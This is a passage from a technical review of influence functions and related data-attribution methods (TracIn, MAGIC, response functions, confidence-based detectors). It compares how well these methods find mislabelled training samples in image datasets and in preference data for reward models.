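| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
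| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Agreement also depended on the test image. For one with a typical loss, the correlation for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 was only 0.09. Weight decay was not a dependable remedy either, since ResNet18 reached 0.69 on CIFAR-10 without it. In the small convolutional network, the estimates agreed well with retraining for the 100 highest-scoring training images but much less for 100 images with low scores. The high scores matter most for finding wrong labels if a person checks from the top of the list.

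On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15, but retraining was a poor standard there because removing one photograph out of 1.2 million changes a network very little. When the researchers continued training for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one of their two test photographs fell by 0.679, a change that can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. This weakens the earlier finding, though it doesn't prove that size has no effect. With at most 25 flowers in each comparison, chance alone could plausibly produce a drop from 0.82 to 0.56. In the same paper, however, agreement fell sharply on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as networks grew.

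Epifano and colleagues mainly criticize the test itself, which continues training from the fitted parameters. This is supposed to stand in for training from scratch with less compute. On Iris the test loss settled smoothly during the extra training, but on MNIST it jumped, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. They also show two cases with the same rank correlation of 0.85. In one, the estimates closely follow the actual changes apart from their scale, while in the other they differ considerably. This second objection matters less for choosing which labels to check, because that requires only the order of the estimates.

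### Five sources of mismatch

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement into five parts.

| Source | Retraining | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Starts again from the initial parameters | Describes changes near the fitted parameters |
| Proximity gap | Lets the parameters move freely | Uses damping, which keeps them near their fitted values |
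| Non-convergence gap | May also improve the fit to the other samples | Describes only the effect of removing the sample |
| Linearisation error | Follows the actual loss and network | Replaces them with simple approximations around the fitted parameters |
| Solver error | None | Comes from an approximate product with the inverse Hessian |

The warm-start gap exists because a large network has many parameter settings that fit the data about equally well, and the starting point affects which one training reaches. The proximity gap exists because adding $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal has the same effect as adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2$ to the training objective, where $\theta_s$ are the parameters at which training stopped. This penalty grows as the parameters move away from $\theta_s$.

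Bae and colleagues measured each part by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training data. They tested models for classification, regression, image reconstruction and language. In every neural network, the first three parts were larger than the last two, usually by a factor of ten or more. In a small language model that they stopped training after ten passes through the data to avoid overfitting, the non-convergence gap was the largest part. In regularised logistic regression, all five parts were small.

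Changing a setting often reduces one part of the error but increases another. More damping makes the inverse product easier to calculate and reduces the linearisation error, but it widens the proximity gap. Longer training reduces the non-convergence gap. Wider networks had less linearisation error, although *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* found that agreement with retraining fell as width grew.

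### What influence functions do predict

Bae and colleagues regard the first three parts as differences between two questions and only the last two as errors. They define a new target, the proximal Bregman response function, that removes the first three. Its parameters after the removal of sample $z_i$ are

$$\arg\min_\theta\left\{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_j(\theta,\theta_s)-\frac1nL(z_i,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2\right\}.$$

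The first term keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to its current ones. The second favors a higher loss on the removed sample, and the third is the damping penalty. Together, they measure how far the network can forget one label while its other predictions and its parameters stay nearly unchanged.

The distance $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence. Let $y$ be the network's new output for training sample $j$, $y_s$ its old output and $\ell_j$ the loss as a function of the output. Then

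$$D_j=\ell_j(y)-\ell_j(y_s)-\nabla\ell_j(y_s)^\top(y-y_s),$$

which is the height of the loss curve above its tangent at the old output. For half the squared error, this equals $\tfrac12(y-y_s)^2$, so the recorded label cancels out. The current parameters are therefore the best possible ones for the first term, even if training stopped early.

In the bearing model, for example, the five labels are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the best constant is 0.2. Suppose training stops at 0.4 instead.

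| Calculation | Prediction after removing the odd 1 | Prediction after removing a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining to convergence | 0 | 0.25 |
| Response function without damping | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Influence function | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Retraining lowers the prediction in both cases, mainly because the model finishes its training. When a sample labeled 0 is left out, its loss falls from 0.08 to 0.03, so it appears to have negative self-influence. The response function instead moves the prediction away from the label that was left out. It gives a self-influence of 0.10 for the odd sample and 0.045 for each zero, and the influence function gives nearly the same predictions.

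Self-influence measured with the response function cannot be negative. The first and third terms are zero at $\theta_s$ and never negative elsewhere, so other parameters can give a lower total only by raising the loss on the removed sample. Exact self-influence has this property only when training reaches a global minimum.

Bae and colleagues tested how closely influence functions match the new target by removing 20 random images, one at a time, from the training data of each of five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. For ResNet-20, the estimated changes in test loss had a linear correlation of 0.09 with the changes from retraining from the original start, 0.02 with those from continuing to train from the fitted parameters, and 0.81 with those given by the response function. For the other four networks, the correlation with retraining from the original start ranged from −0.55 to 0.45,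 while the correlation with the response function was at least 0.93.

With only 20 removals, two unrelated lists would often have a correlation anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, so most of the figures for retraining are consistent with no relation. The figures for the response function are far too high to be due to chance. They show that the approximations work for the question Bae and colleagues defined, but not that users want that question answered. Bae and colleagues argue that it is close enough for finding mislabelled samples, and they tested this separately.

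### Influence that fades during training

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined what happens as training continues after a small change in the data. Suppose that two runs start from the same parameters and use the same batches, but one gives some samples an extra weight $\varepsilon$. Let $S$ be the sum of the step sizes so far. The distance between the two sets of parameters is then at most

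$$C\varepsilon S\left(1+e^{2AS}\right),$$

where $C$ limits how much the extra weight changes the gradient and $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. The bound grows exponentially with $S$. An influence function treats the distance as proportional to $\varepsilon$, and that approximation may fail once the two runs have moved far apart.

Schioppa and colleagues measured the distance between the runs, because an upper bound alone doesn't prove that they separate so quickly. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, and trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10. In both cases, the distance grew roughly exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

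They then tested the scores' predictions by starting from a checkpoint, slightly lowering the weight of one training sample, continuing training, and recording the loss on 16 test samples after each step. They did this for each of 32 training samples and compared the changes in loss with influence scores from the starting checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high for the first few steps and then fell quickly to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily. Random differences between runs can't explain this, because every run used the same batches and random choices.

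Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores predict the effect of a few further training steps, but not of complete retraining. They also found the scores useful over those few steps for correcting wrong predictions. When a model misclassified a test sample, they selected the 50 training samples that most supported the wrong prediction, relabeled them with the test sample's correct label, and trained for up to 50 more steps. This corrected more mistakes than doing the same with random training samples that had the wrongly predicted label. The advantage was large for BERT and about 2% for the ResNet.

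The same work reports that damping can suit a real network poorly. The most negative curvature in the ResNet was about −5, so damping would have to exceed 5 to make the curvature positive in every direction. The usual penalty on large parameters was around 0.0001.

### Following the effect through the whole run

A sample's effect also depends on when the model trains on it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, consider removing a sample from a single training step $s$ while keeping all the later batches the same. The effect on a held-out loss at the end of training, after $T$ steps, is approximately

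$$\eta_s\,g^\top\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\right]g_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is the training sample's gradient at step $s$, $g$ is the held-out gradient at the end, $\eta_k$ is the step size, and $H_k$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $k$. The product in brackets describes how later training changes the sample's effect. In a direction where $\eta_kH_k$ is 0.01 at every step, 37% of the effect remains after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500, while in a flat direction nearly all of it remains. TracIn leaves out this product, as Schioppa and colleagues also point out.

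Wang and colleagues' formula can give two identical samples different effects if they appear at different times in training. An influence function always gives them the same score because it uses only the final model. In a test on a language model with 410 million parameters, the average influence of a training batch was high very briefly at the start, low for a long period, and then higher again later in training. Large language models are often trained on each text only once, so a high score may partly reflect when the text appeared. Repeating the training in a different order would help to separate the effect of timing from the effect of the label.

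Newer methods avoid the approximation by differentiating the entire training run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat the final loss on a test sample as a function $f(w)$ of the weights given to the training samples. Ordinary training gives every sample a weight of 1, and leaving a sample out reduces its weight to 0. The estimated leave-one-out effect is

$$-\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}.$$

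MAGIC calculates this derivative by going backwards through the training steps and adding up the contribution of each sample's weight at every step. It doesn't need an inverse Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum. The starting parameters, data order and all other random choices stay fixed, so the estimate is for one particular model rather than an average over possible runs.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining with everything else unchanged. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predicted test losses had an average rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses. The best older method they tested reached about 0.25. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to follow instructions. There, MAGIC reached 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing.

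In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured MAGIC again with ten ResNet-9 models. They retrained each model 300 times for each amount of data removed. The average correlation was 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5%. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases.

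These results show that the fading Schioppa and colleagues found is not inevitable, because one calculation can predict the outcome of a complete run even in a large network. They calculated their scores at a single checkpoint, while MAGIC accounts for every step. MAGIC requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights must not change the derivative erratically. Many standard training procedures do not meet this requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred initial steps were often enough to make the rest of training smooth, but the method then does not account for what the model learned from the data in those steps.

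MAGIC takes as much computation as three to five training runs for a single test sample. Chen and colleagues explain that one backward calculation can handle any weighted combination of test losses, including their average. A user can therefore estimate the held-out influence of all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with the computation of a few training runs.

Self-influence requires a separate calculation for each training image. For CIFAR-10, this would take as much computation as 150,000 to 250,000 training runs, about three to five times as much as direct leave-one-out. Chen and colleagues developed a way to handle many separate losses with less computation, by measuring a few well-chosen combinations of them. For 500 test images, the correlation was 0.34 with 50 combinations and 0.45 with 100.

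Even an exact derivative can greatly understate the self-influence of a memorised label. Suppose a network's loss on a mislabelled image is 0.010 when the image has full weight, 0.011 when its weight is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is absent. Extrapolating linearly from the first two values gives a self-influence of 0.01, but the true value is about 4.59. MAGIC's high correlations are for test losses after removing random groups of training examples, so they are not evidence that it would estimate self-influence accurately in this case.

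### Whether a second run gives the same ranking

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and the letter A from B. They varied the starting parameters, the order of the data or the batch size, and compared how each pair of networks ranked the training images by their influence on each of 200 test images. For influence functions, the average rank correlation between two networks was never above 0.07, even with the exact Hessian and damping. Actual leave-one-out retraining was hardly better, with a correlation of no more than 0.12.

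K and Søgaard describe all the methods they tested as extremely sensitive, but their results differ widely between methods. Rankings from TracIn with checkpoints had correlations of 0.83 to 0.95. Averaging the scores over 20 networks made TracIn more repeatable, with correlations of 0.94 for digits and 0.99 for letters, but the correlations for influence functions stayed at zero.

Those experiments concerned the loss on test images, whereas Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, studied self-influence. They used Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia, and Paracrawl, a very noisy collection of translated sentences from the web. They trained each model twice with different seeds, data orders and batch sizes, and scored the training samples with TracIn and with Arnoldi iteration. On Natural Questions, they also compared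 models of different designs, using only Arnoldi iteration.

The table includes the share of samples in the top 10% of one ranking that are also in the top 10% of the other. For two random rankings, this share would be about 10%.

| Score | What changed between runs | Rank correlation | Shared top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out on test digits | Starting parameters | 0.04 | 19% |
| Influence function on test digits | Starting parameters | 0.01 | 26% |
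| TracIn on test digits | Starting parameters | 0.83 | 56% |
| Self-influence, Natural Questions | Seeds, order and batch size | 0.78 to 0.95 | 78% to 88% |
| Self-influence, Paracrawl | Seeds, order and batch size | 0.73 to 0.90 | 41% to 65% |
| Self-influence, Natural Questions | Model size, from 220 to 770 million parameters | 0.43 to 0.63 | 42% to 68% |
| Self-influence, Natural Questions | Type of attention | 0.29 to 0.59 | 42% to 61% |

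The ranges in the table cover different choices of layers. They also cover both methods where Bejan and colleagues used both. Each of their comparisons uses a single pair of models, so the figures could vary with other random seeds.

Self-influence is probably more repeatable than influence on a test sample partly because it depends on the size of a sample's own gradient. A sample that is hard to fit tends to have a large gradient in every run. Influence on a test sample also depends on the angle between the training and test samples' gradients, and a small change in that angle can reverse the sign of the influence.

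Repeatability also depends on the method. An exact inverse Hessian gives the most weight to directions of low curvature, where a small difference between two networks can change a score enormously. Arnoldi iteration and TracIn give those directions less weight, which would explain why TracIn was fairly stable even for test images. The detail these methods lose might have changed in a second run anyway.

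The best choice of layers depends on whether the seed or the model design changes between runs. With Arnoldi iteration on Natural Questions, scores from the last layers were the most stable across seeds (0.93) but the least stable across designs (0.43 and 0.29). Scores from the first layers were more stable across designs (0.63 and 0.59). Someone who calculates scores with a small model to clean data for a larger one should therefore not rely on the last layers alone.

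A user can make the same check by training twice with different seeds, taking as many of the top-ranked samples from each run as a person has time to inspect, and counting how many appear in both sets. If the overlap is small, much of what that person inspects will depend on chance. A large overlap is necessary but not sufficient, because a sample may score highly in every run for reasons unrelated to its label. Bejan and colleagues looked at 205 expert-reviewed examples from Natural Questions, where the rankings were very stable, and found that none of the mislabeled ones were in the top 20% for self-influence.

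### Why an inaccurate score can still find wrong labels

A score can agree poorly with retraining and still be useful for finding wrong labels. Suppose ten of 100 samples are mislabelled, and both true self-influence and its estimate rank those ten highest, but the two rankings are unrelated within the ten and within the other 90. The expected rank correlation is only 0.27, yet a person who checks the ten highest estimates finds every error. With five errors, the expected correlation would be about 0.14, and with none it would be zero.

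Most of the comparisons with retraining used datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose labels are nearly all correct. The resulting correlations therefore depend mainly on how well a method orders correctly labelled samples, which matters little to someone looking for errors. A more relevant test would be to choose some samples known to be mislabelled and others known to be correct, retrain without each one in turn, and check whether the estimate separates the two groups as clearly as retraining does.

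The response function suggests why the scores may still separate wrong labels from correct ones when retraining changes their values. The network can forget a wrong label without changing its predictions for similar images, because those images have other labels, and the loss on the wrong label then rises considerably. When the label is correct, the predictions for similar images help keep its loss low. This doesn't require the network to have converged, or a new run to end at the same parameters.

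The cause of an error in the estimate matters more than its size. The wrong labels may stay at the top of the ranking if the error comes from extra training or a different starting point, but memorisation can move them to the bottom. In that case, an earlier checkpoint may help, but a more accurate inverse Hessian will not.

Held-out influence must be estimated more accurately, because it is usually so close to zero that a small error can reverse its sign. MAGIC could help in practice here, since one backward calculation covers the whole training set. The result describes only one training run, but averaging over five seeds would take no more computation than about 15 to 25 training runs.

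## Ranking samples and finding planted errors

To measure how well a score finds wrong labels, researchers have to know which labels are wrong. They usually take a dataset whose labels are nearly all correct and change some of them on purpose. The standard test has five steps:

1. Choose a share of the training samples at random, often 10%, and give them wrong labels.
2. Train a model on the altered data.
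3. Score every training sample and sort the list, with the highest self-influence or the lowest held-out influence first.
4. Go down the list and count the planted errors.
5. Plot the share of planted errors found so far against the share of the list inspected.

Each point on the curve is the recall, or the share of errors found, after inspecting a given fraction of the samples. Inspecting 20% of the samples in random order finds about 20% of the errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect ranking puts all of them in the first 10%.

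Many papers give a single number instead of the curve, most often the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC can be high even when there are few wrong labels at the top of the list. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and each wrong label ranks above 95% of the correct ones but below the other 5%. The AUC is 0.95, but the first 495 labels a person inspects are all correct.

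Planted errors can also make a method look better than it is if researchers use them to choose its settings. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) divides each self-influence by the sum of the scores of the top-ranked training samples. It uses the top ten samples for one network and the top 100 for another because those numbers worked best for finding the planted errors. Someone with a real dataset doesn't know which labels are wrong, so they can't tune the score this way.

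### Results from 2017 to 2025

Koh and Liang ran this test on Enron1, a collection of emails marked as spam or not spam. They flipped the labels on 10% of 4,147 emails and trained a logistic regression model on the words in them. They simulated a person who checks the emails in a given order and corrects every flipped label they find. Over 40 repeats, each with different flips, checking emails in order of self-influence found the errors sooner than checking them in order of training loss or at random.

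For this model, estimated self-influence is leverage times a factor that increases with loss, so the self-influence and loss rankings differ only because of leverage. An email with a flipped label and unusual words can pull the model towards the wrong label, which lowers the email's loss. Multiplying by leverage helps correct for this.

Pruthi and colleagues planted more plausible errors. They first trained a network on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, then gave 10% of the photographs the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the errors. The figure was below 50% for influence functions and for representer points, another method for tracing predictions to training samples. TracIn also did better on MNIST.

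Some of TracIn's lead over influence functions on CIFAR-10 may come from its use of earlier checkpoints rather than from its formula. TracIn used nine checkpoints, some from before the network had memorised the wrong labels, while the influence functions used only the final network, which had memorised nearly all of them.

In 2022, the researchers who proposed the response function took a tenth of MNIST and gave 10% of the images random labels. When they ranked the images by self-influence, measured with the response function, the top 20% contained over 80% of the errors. Influence functions gave similar results.

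*The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) reports a much worse result. A ResNet-18 was trained for 100 passes on 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 20% of which had been assigned random classes. Finding 80% of the errors meant checking the top 75% of the photographs as ranked by influence functions, and checking that many in random order would have found 75% of the errors. One likely reason is that 2,000 photographs are too few for the network to learn the classes well, so it has to memorise many correct labels too, and their gradients can be as large as those of the wrong ones.

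The same paper proposes an alternative, Forward-INF, which changes the trained network to raise its loss on chosen samples and then measures how much each training sample's loss has changed. For self-influence, the chosen samples are the training data themselves. Correctly labelled samples have more support from similar samples, so their losses should change less. Forward-INF found over 80% of the errors within the first 300 photographs. Since 80% of 400 is 320, some of the 400 random classes must have been correct by chance. If one in ten was correct, there were 360 errors, and 80% of them is 288.

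The choice of estimator seems to matter less on easier tests. *Integrated Influence* (2025) compared several methods on 1,000 images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, with 10% of the labels flipped, and all reached similar AUCs. Panda and colleagues likewise found that f-INE performed about as well as TracIn.

### Self-influence and held-out influence under one estimator

These tests all rank samples by self-influence. Myrtakis and colleagues compared self-influence with held-out influence, estimating both with TracIn on the last layer. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), and trained networks from scratch on three tabular datasets. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

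Three scores combine a training sample's effects on the held-out data. The first is the plain sum of the effects, which is the usual held-out influence. The second is the average size of the effects, ignoring their signs. The third, GD-class, adds up the effects separately for each class and keeps the lowest total.

Self-influence was the best score for uniform errors, on both image and tabular data and across networks. The plain sum was the worst, which Myrtakis and colleagues attribute to cancellation, where a sample's positive and negative effects add up to almost nothing. For example, a dog labelled "cat" can make the network worse at recognising dogs but more likely to predict "cat", which lowers the loss on held-out cats. The next table illustrates this with invented effects on one held-out dog and one held-out cat.

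| Training sample | Effect on the dog | Effect on the cat | Sum | Average size | Lowest class total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog labelled "cat" | −3 | +2 | −1 | 2.5 | −3 |
| Dog labelled "dog" | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

Cancellation may not be the whole explanation. Myrtakis and colleagues say they ranked all four scores from highest to lowest. In TracIn, a positive score means a sample helps, so this order puts the most helpful samples first for the plain sum. In the table, the correct label would come first by the sum and by the lowest class total. If the experiments followed this description, they did not test held-out influence as people normally use it, with the most harmful samples first. The average size does not have this problem, but it also did worse than self-influence.

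Myrtakis and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels from 1% to 30% and found that self-influence did worse when errors were few. This is partly because they flagged as many samples as there were errors, so random guessing would be right 1% of the time at the lowest rate and 30% at the highest. Detection also fell substantially when they changed labels in only one class, especially for networks trained from scratch. Changing only one class leaves fewer errors in the dataset as a whole, and when the wrong labels all move samples from one class to another, training on some of them can also help the model fit the rest.

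The researchers placed groups of pictures from a different dataset, such as clothes, among handwritten digits and gave them digit labels. None of the four scores found these pictures, which the network classified with 100% accuracy. This planted form of open-set noise shows that self-influence can miss errors that are obvious to a person.

### Errors in one class and a targeted held-out set

Held-out influence did much better in an experiment that used it in the normal direction. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) took the 11,791 MNIST training images of 4s and 9s and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. They trained a small network and estimated each training image's average influence on the test images the network got wrong. To save computation, they used only the diagonal of the Hessian, which treats every parameter separately.

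Almost 90% of the wrong labels had an influence below −0.5, compared with 0.4% of the correct ones. That is about 1,070 wrong labels and 40 correct ones, so a person could find these errors by inspecting about 9% of the images.

Using misclassified test images as the held-out data probably helped. A network that learns from 9s labelled "4" will tend to mistake other 9s for 4s, so the wrong labels directly affected many of these images. But the researchers needed correct test labels to know which images the network got wrong.

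The results were weaker on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues flipped 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and trained a ResNet18. The wrong labels again tended to be more harmful, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the correct ones. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. If 10% to 20% of all labels were wrong, ten randomly chosen images would include three or more with wrong labels 7% to 32% of the time. The researchers suggest that the network may not have learned the X-rays well and that a Hessian for only the last layer may have been too crude.

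### Accuracy after removing suspect samples

The experiments in which Yang and colleagues removed the most suspect 5% of samples and retrained also allow a comparison of the two scores on natural errors. The next table gives the accuracy for each dataset, for scores that use only the final network's gradients. The first three rows use the same photographs, which three people labelled.

| Dataset | Source of the wrong labels | No removal | Held-out influence | Self-influence |
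|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | Majority vote of three annotators, 9% wrong | 91.6% | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, random | First annotator, 17% wrong | 90.3% | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | Least consistent of the three labels, 40% wrong | 85.7% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100N | Human annotators, 100 classes | 56.4% | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Animal-10N | Human annotators, ten kinds of animal | 80.5% | 81.2% | 81.8% |

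Neither score is consistently better. Held-out influence leads by 0.3 to 0.4 points on the three versions of CIFAR-10N, and self-influence leads by 0.6 and 1.4 points on the other two datasets. The three CIFAR-10N results are not independent because they use the same photographs.

Accuracy after removal only indirectly measures how many errors a score finds. When 40% of the labels are wrong, removing 5% of the samples leaves at least seven eighths of the errors in place. Accuracy also depends on which correctly labelled samples are removed by mistake.

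Held-out influence did worse when Yang and colleagues summed it over checkpoints. Myrtakis and colleagues also summed held-out effects over training, which may have made held-out influence look worse in their comparison.

### Preference labels for chatbots

Developers often train chatbots with preference labels. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A reward model, usually a fine-tuned language model, then learns to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. If $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, the loss is

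$$L=\ln\left(1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}\right).$$

In a preference pair, the only possible wrong label is the opposite choice, so researchers plant errors by swapping the two answers. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps each pair with a fixed probability of up to 30%.

If a model has not yet fitted a swapped label, the swap raises its loss by exactly the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 for the correct label and 2.13 for the swapped one. With a gap of 0.1, the losses are 0.64 and 0.74. A swap is therefore harder to notice when the two answers are closer in quality. People also disagree most about pairs of similar quality, and for some of these neither choice is really wrong.

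This ambiguity may explain why estimates of natural noise differ so widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.4% of labels are wrong in one public dataset, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and 48% in SHP. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites more than 25% for HH-RLHF. With two possible labels, an error rate of 50% would be no better than chance, so the highest estimates probably count many close calls as errors.

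In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted errors that imitate two known habits of annotators. They made two versions of a set of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, flipping 6.6% of the labels in one to favour the longer answer and 4.2% in the other to favour the more sycophantic answer. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on each version and estimated held-out influence with DataInf.

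They chose the held-out data to match each habit. They used 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and short to find the length errors, and 171 pairs in which it was helpful and objective to find the sycophancy errors. Influence had an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, while detectors based on the reward model's confidence or on distance from the held-out pairs reached about 0.6. Influence also found more of the errors than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, at the same false-alarm rate. Its lead over GPT-4o was 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

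Much of this success depends on knowing what kind of error to look for. When Min and colleagues took the held-out pairs from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62. For the length errors, simply comparing the two answers' lengths would also have been a useful baseline, since every flip favoured the longer answer. But 50 well-chosen held-out pairs were enough for accurate detection, and an expert could label that many quickly.

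Trying several held-out sets takes little extra computation. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000 and stored the result. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11 hours, but calculating the influence scores afterwards took 92 seconds.

The same method also found errors that were already in the original data. When people checked the 100 most suspect pairs, they judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

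A smaller experiment without planted errors found little benefit from removing harmful pairs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, fine-tuned a language model with about one billion parameters on 8,500 pairs of short summaries. They estimated held-out influence with conjugate gradients and 100 held-out pairs. Removing the most harmful 10% raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs. Without the Hessian, the score was about as good as random selection at finding harmful pairs. Yang and colleagues found no disadvantage to omitting the Hessian on images, but the differences are so small that the two results do not clearly conflict.

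### Whether cheaper signals do as well

Many detectors need only the model's predictions, not gradients or a Hessian. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) tests several of them. The simplest, small loss, treats samples with a high loss after training as suspect. Area under the margin takes the network's output for the recorded label minus its highest output for any other label, and adds up this difference over the course of training. A low total suggests that the label is wrong.

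Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, compared self-influence with scores that take less computation. They fine-tuned two kinds of pretrained image network on datasets with human errors and datasets with planted ones, for 40 passes, until the networks had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, the training loss, the length of the gradient and self-influence all had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.76. Self-influence was hardly any better than the loss at finding errors.

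All three shrink as the network memorises a label. The gradient shrinks because it contains a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the recorded label. Li and colleagues remove this factor by dividing the size of each entry in the gradient by the total size of all the entries. The result, which they call the gradient allocation, describes which parameters a sample would change most, regardless of the gradient's overall size.

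One test for whether a sample's label is wrong starts by averaging the allocations of all the samples recorded in each class. It then finds the other class whose average is most similar to the sample's own allocation, relabels the sample with that class, and recalculates its allocation. If the sample fits the new class better than it fitted the recorded one, the test flags it. For example, the allocation of a cat labelled "dog" isn't very similar to either class's average, but it becomes similar to the other cats' allocations when the label is changed to "cat". Scoring 5,000 images this way takes 14 to 27 seconds on one GPU.

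The next table gives average AUCs for networks that had fitted their wrong labels. The first three rows cover 22 combinations of dataset and network. The last row covers 11 of these, on which the allocation test averaged 0.958.

| Score | What it needs besides the final network | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation test | Nothing | 0.949 |
| Loss, gradient length, self-influence and two scores based on features | Nothing | 0.73 to 0.89 |
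| TracIn self-influence | Checkpoints from training | 0.935 |
| Confident learning | Four more training runs | 0.969 |

One feature-based score, a vote among neighbours, flags a sample when most of the ten training samples that the network represents most similarly have a different label. When 39% of the labels were wrong, it flagged 45% of the samples after two passes through the data but only 9% after 40. As the network memorises a wrong label, it moves the sample closer to others with that label, so more of the sample's neighbours share it.

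TracIn did much better than self-influence from the final network, and not significantly worse than the allocation test. Its advantage comes largely from using earlier checkpoints, which also improve scores that take less computation. After two passes, when the networks had fitted few wrong labels, the loss separated wrong labels from correct ones about as well as the allocation test. The best score at that stage came from comparing each sample's features with the average features of each class.

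Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many detectors that use only the predictions recorded during training. No method was best everywhere, but one was near the top in every setting they tested. It averages the network's probabilities over all passes through the data. With $\bar p_y$ as the average for the recorded label and $\bar p_k$ as the average for another class, the score is

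$$\ln\Big(\max_{k\ne y}\bar p_k\Big)-\ln\bar p_y.$$

The ten-class network from the discussion of checkpoints shows why averaging helps. Its probability for a wrong recorded label falls from 0.1 to about 0.01, then rises to 0.99, while its probability for the true class rises from 0.1 to 0.9, then falls almost to zero. The averages are 0.37 and 0.33, which gives a score of about −0.1. A correctly labelled sample scores about −2.9, so the scores differ widely even though the final network fits both labels equally well. The method needs no gradients or saved checkpoints. Pickler and colleagues did not include gradient-based scores in the benchmark, so the results do not show whether this score beats TracIn.

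Confident learning, which had the highest AUC in the table, is closely related to leave-one-out loss. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) explains that it divides the data into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. It then estimates how many samples recorded in one class belong to another. Because each prediction comes from a model that has not seen the sample, the negative logarithm of the probability for the recorded label approximates the leave-one-out loss. With four parts, this takes four training runs instead of one for every sample, but the approximation will usually be somewhat too high because each model trains on only three quarters of the data.

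In Li and colleagues' experiments, those four runs took about 23 minutes, compared with 14 seconds for the allocation test. About 85% of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong, compared with 94% for the allocation test, but confident learning flagged more samples and found more of the errors. If there is time for a few extra training runs, confident learning is a more reliable way to use leave-one-out loss than estimating self-influence from a network that has already memorised its labels.

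A different advantage of held-out influence over these detectors is that the user can define which errors matter by choosing the held-out data. Min and colleagues simulated annotators who preferred long answers, a consistent pattern that a reward model could learn. A detector that looks only for labels to which the model assigns low probability may miss such errors, but influence on a held-out set of good short answers can reveal them.

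## Telling wrong labels from rare, ambiguous or repeated samples

A ranking by self-influence can place correct labels high because no other training sample supports them, and wrong labels low because other samples repeat the same mistake. Estimating self-influence more accurately solves neither problem, because even the exact value only measures how much the model depends on a sample to predict its recorded label.

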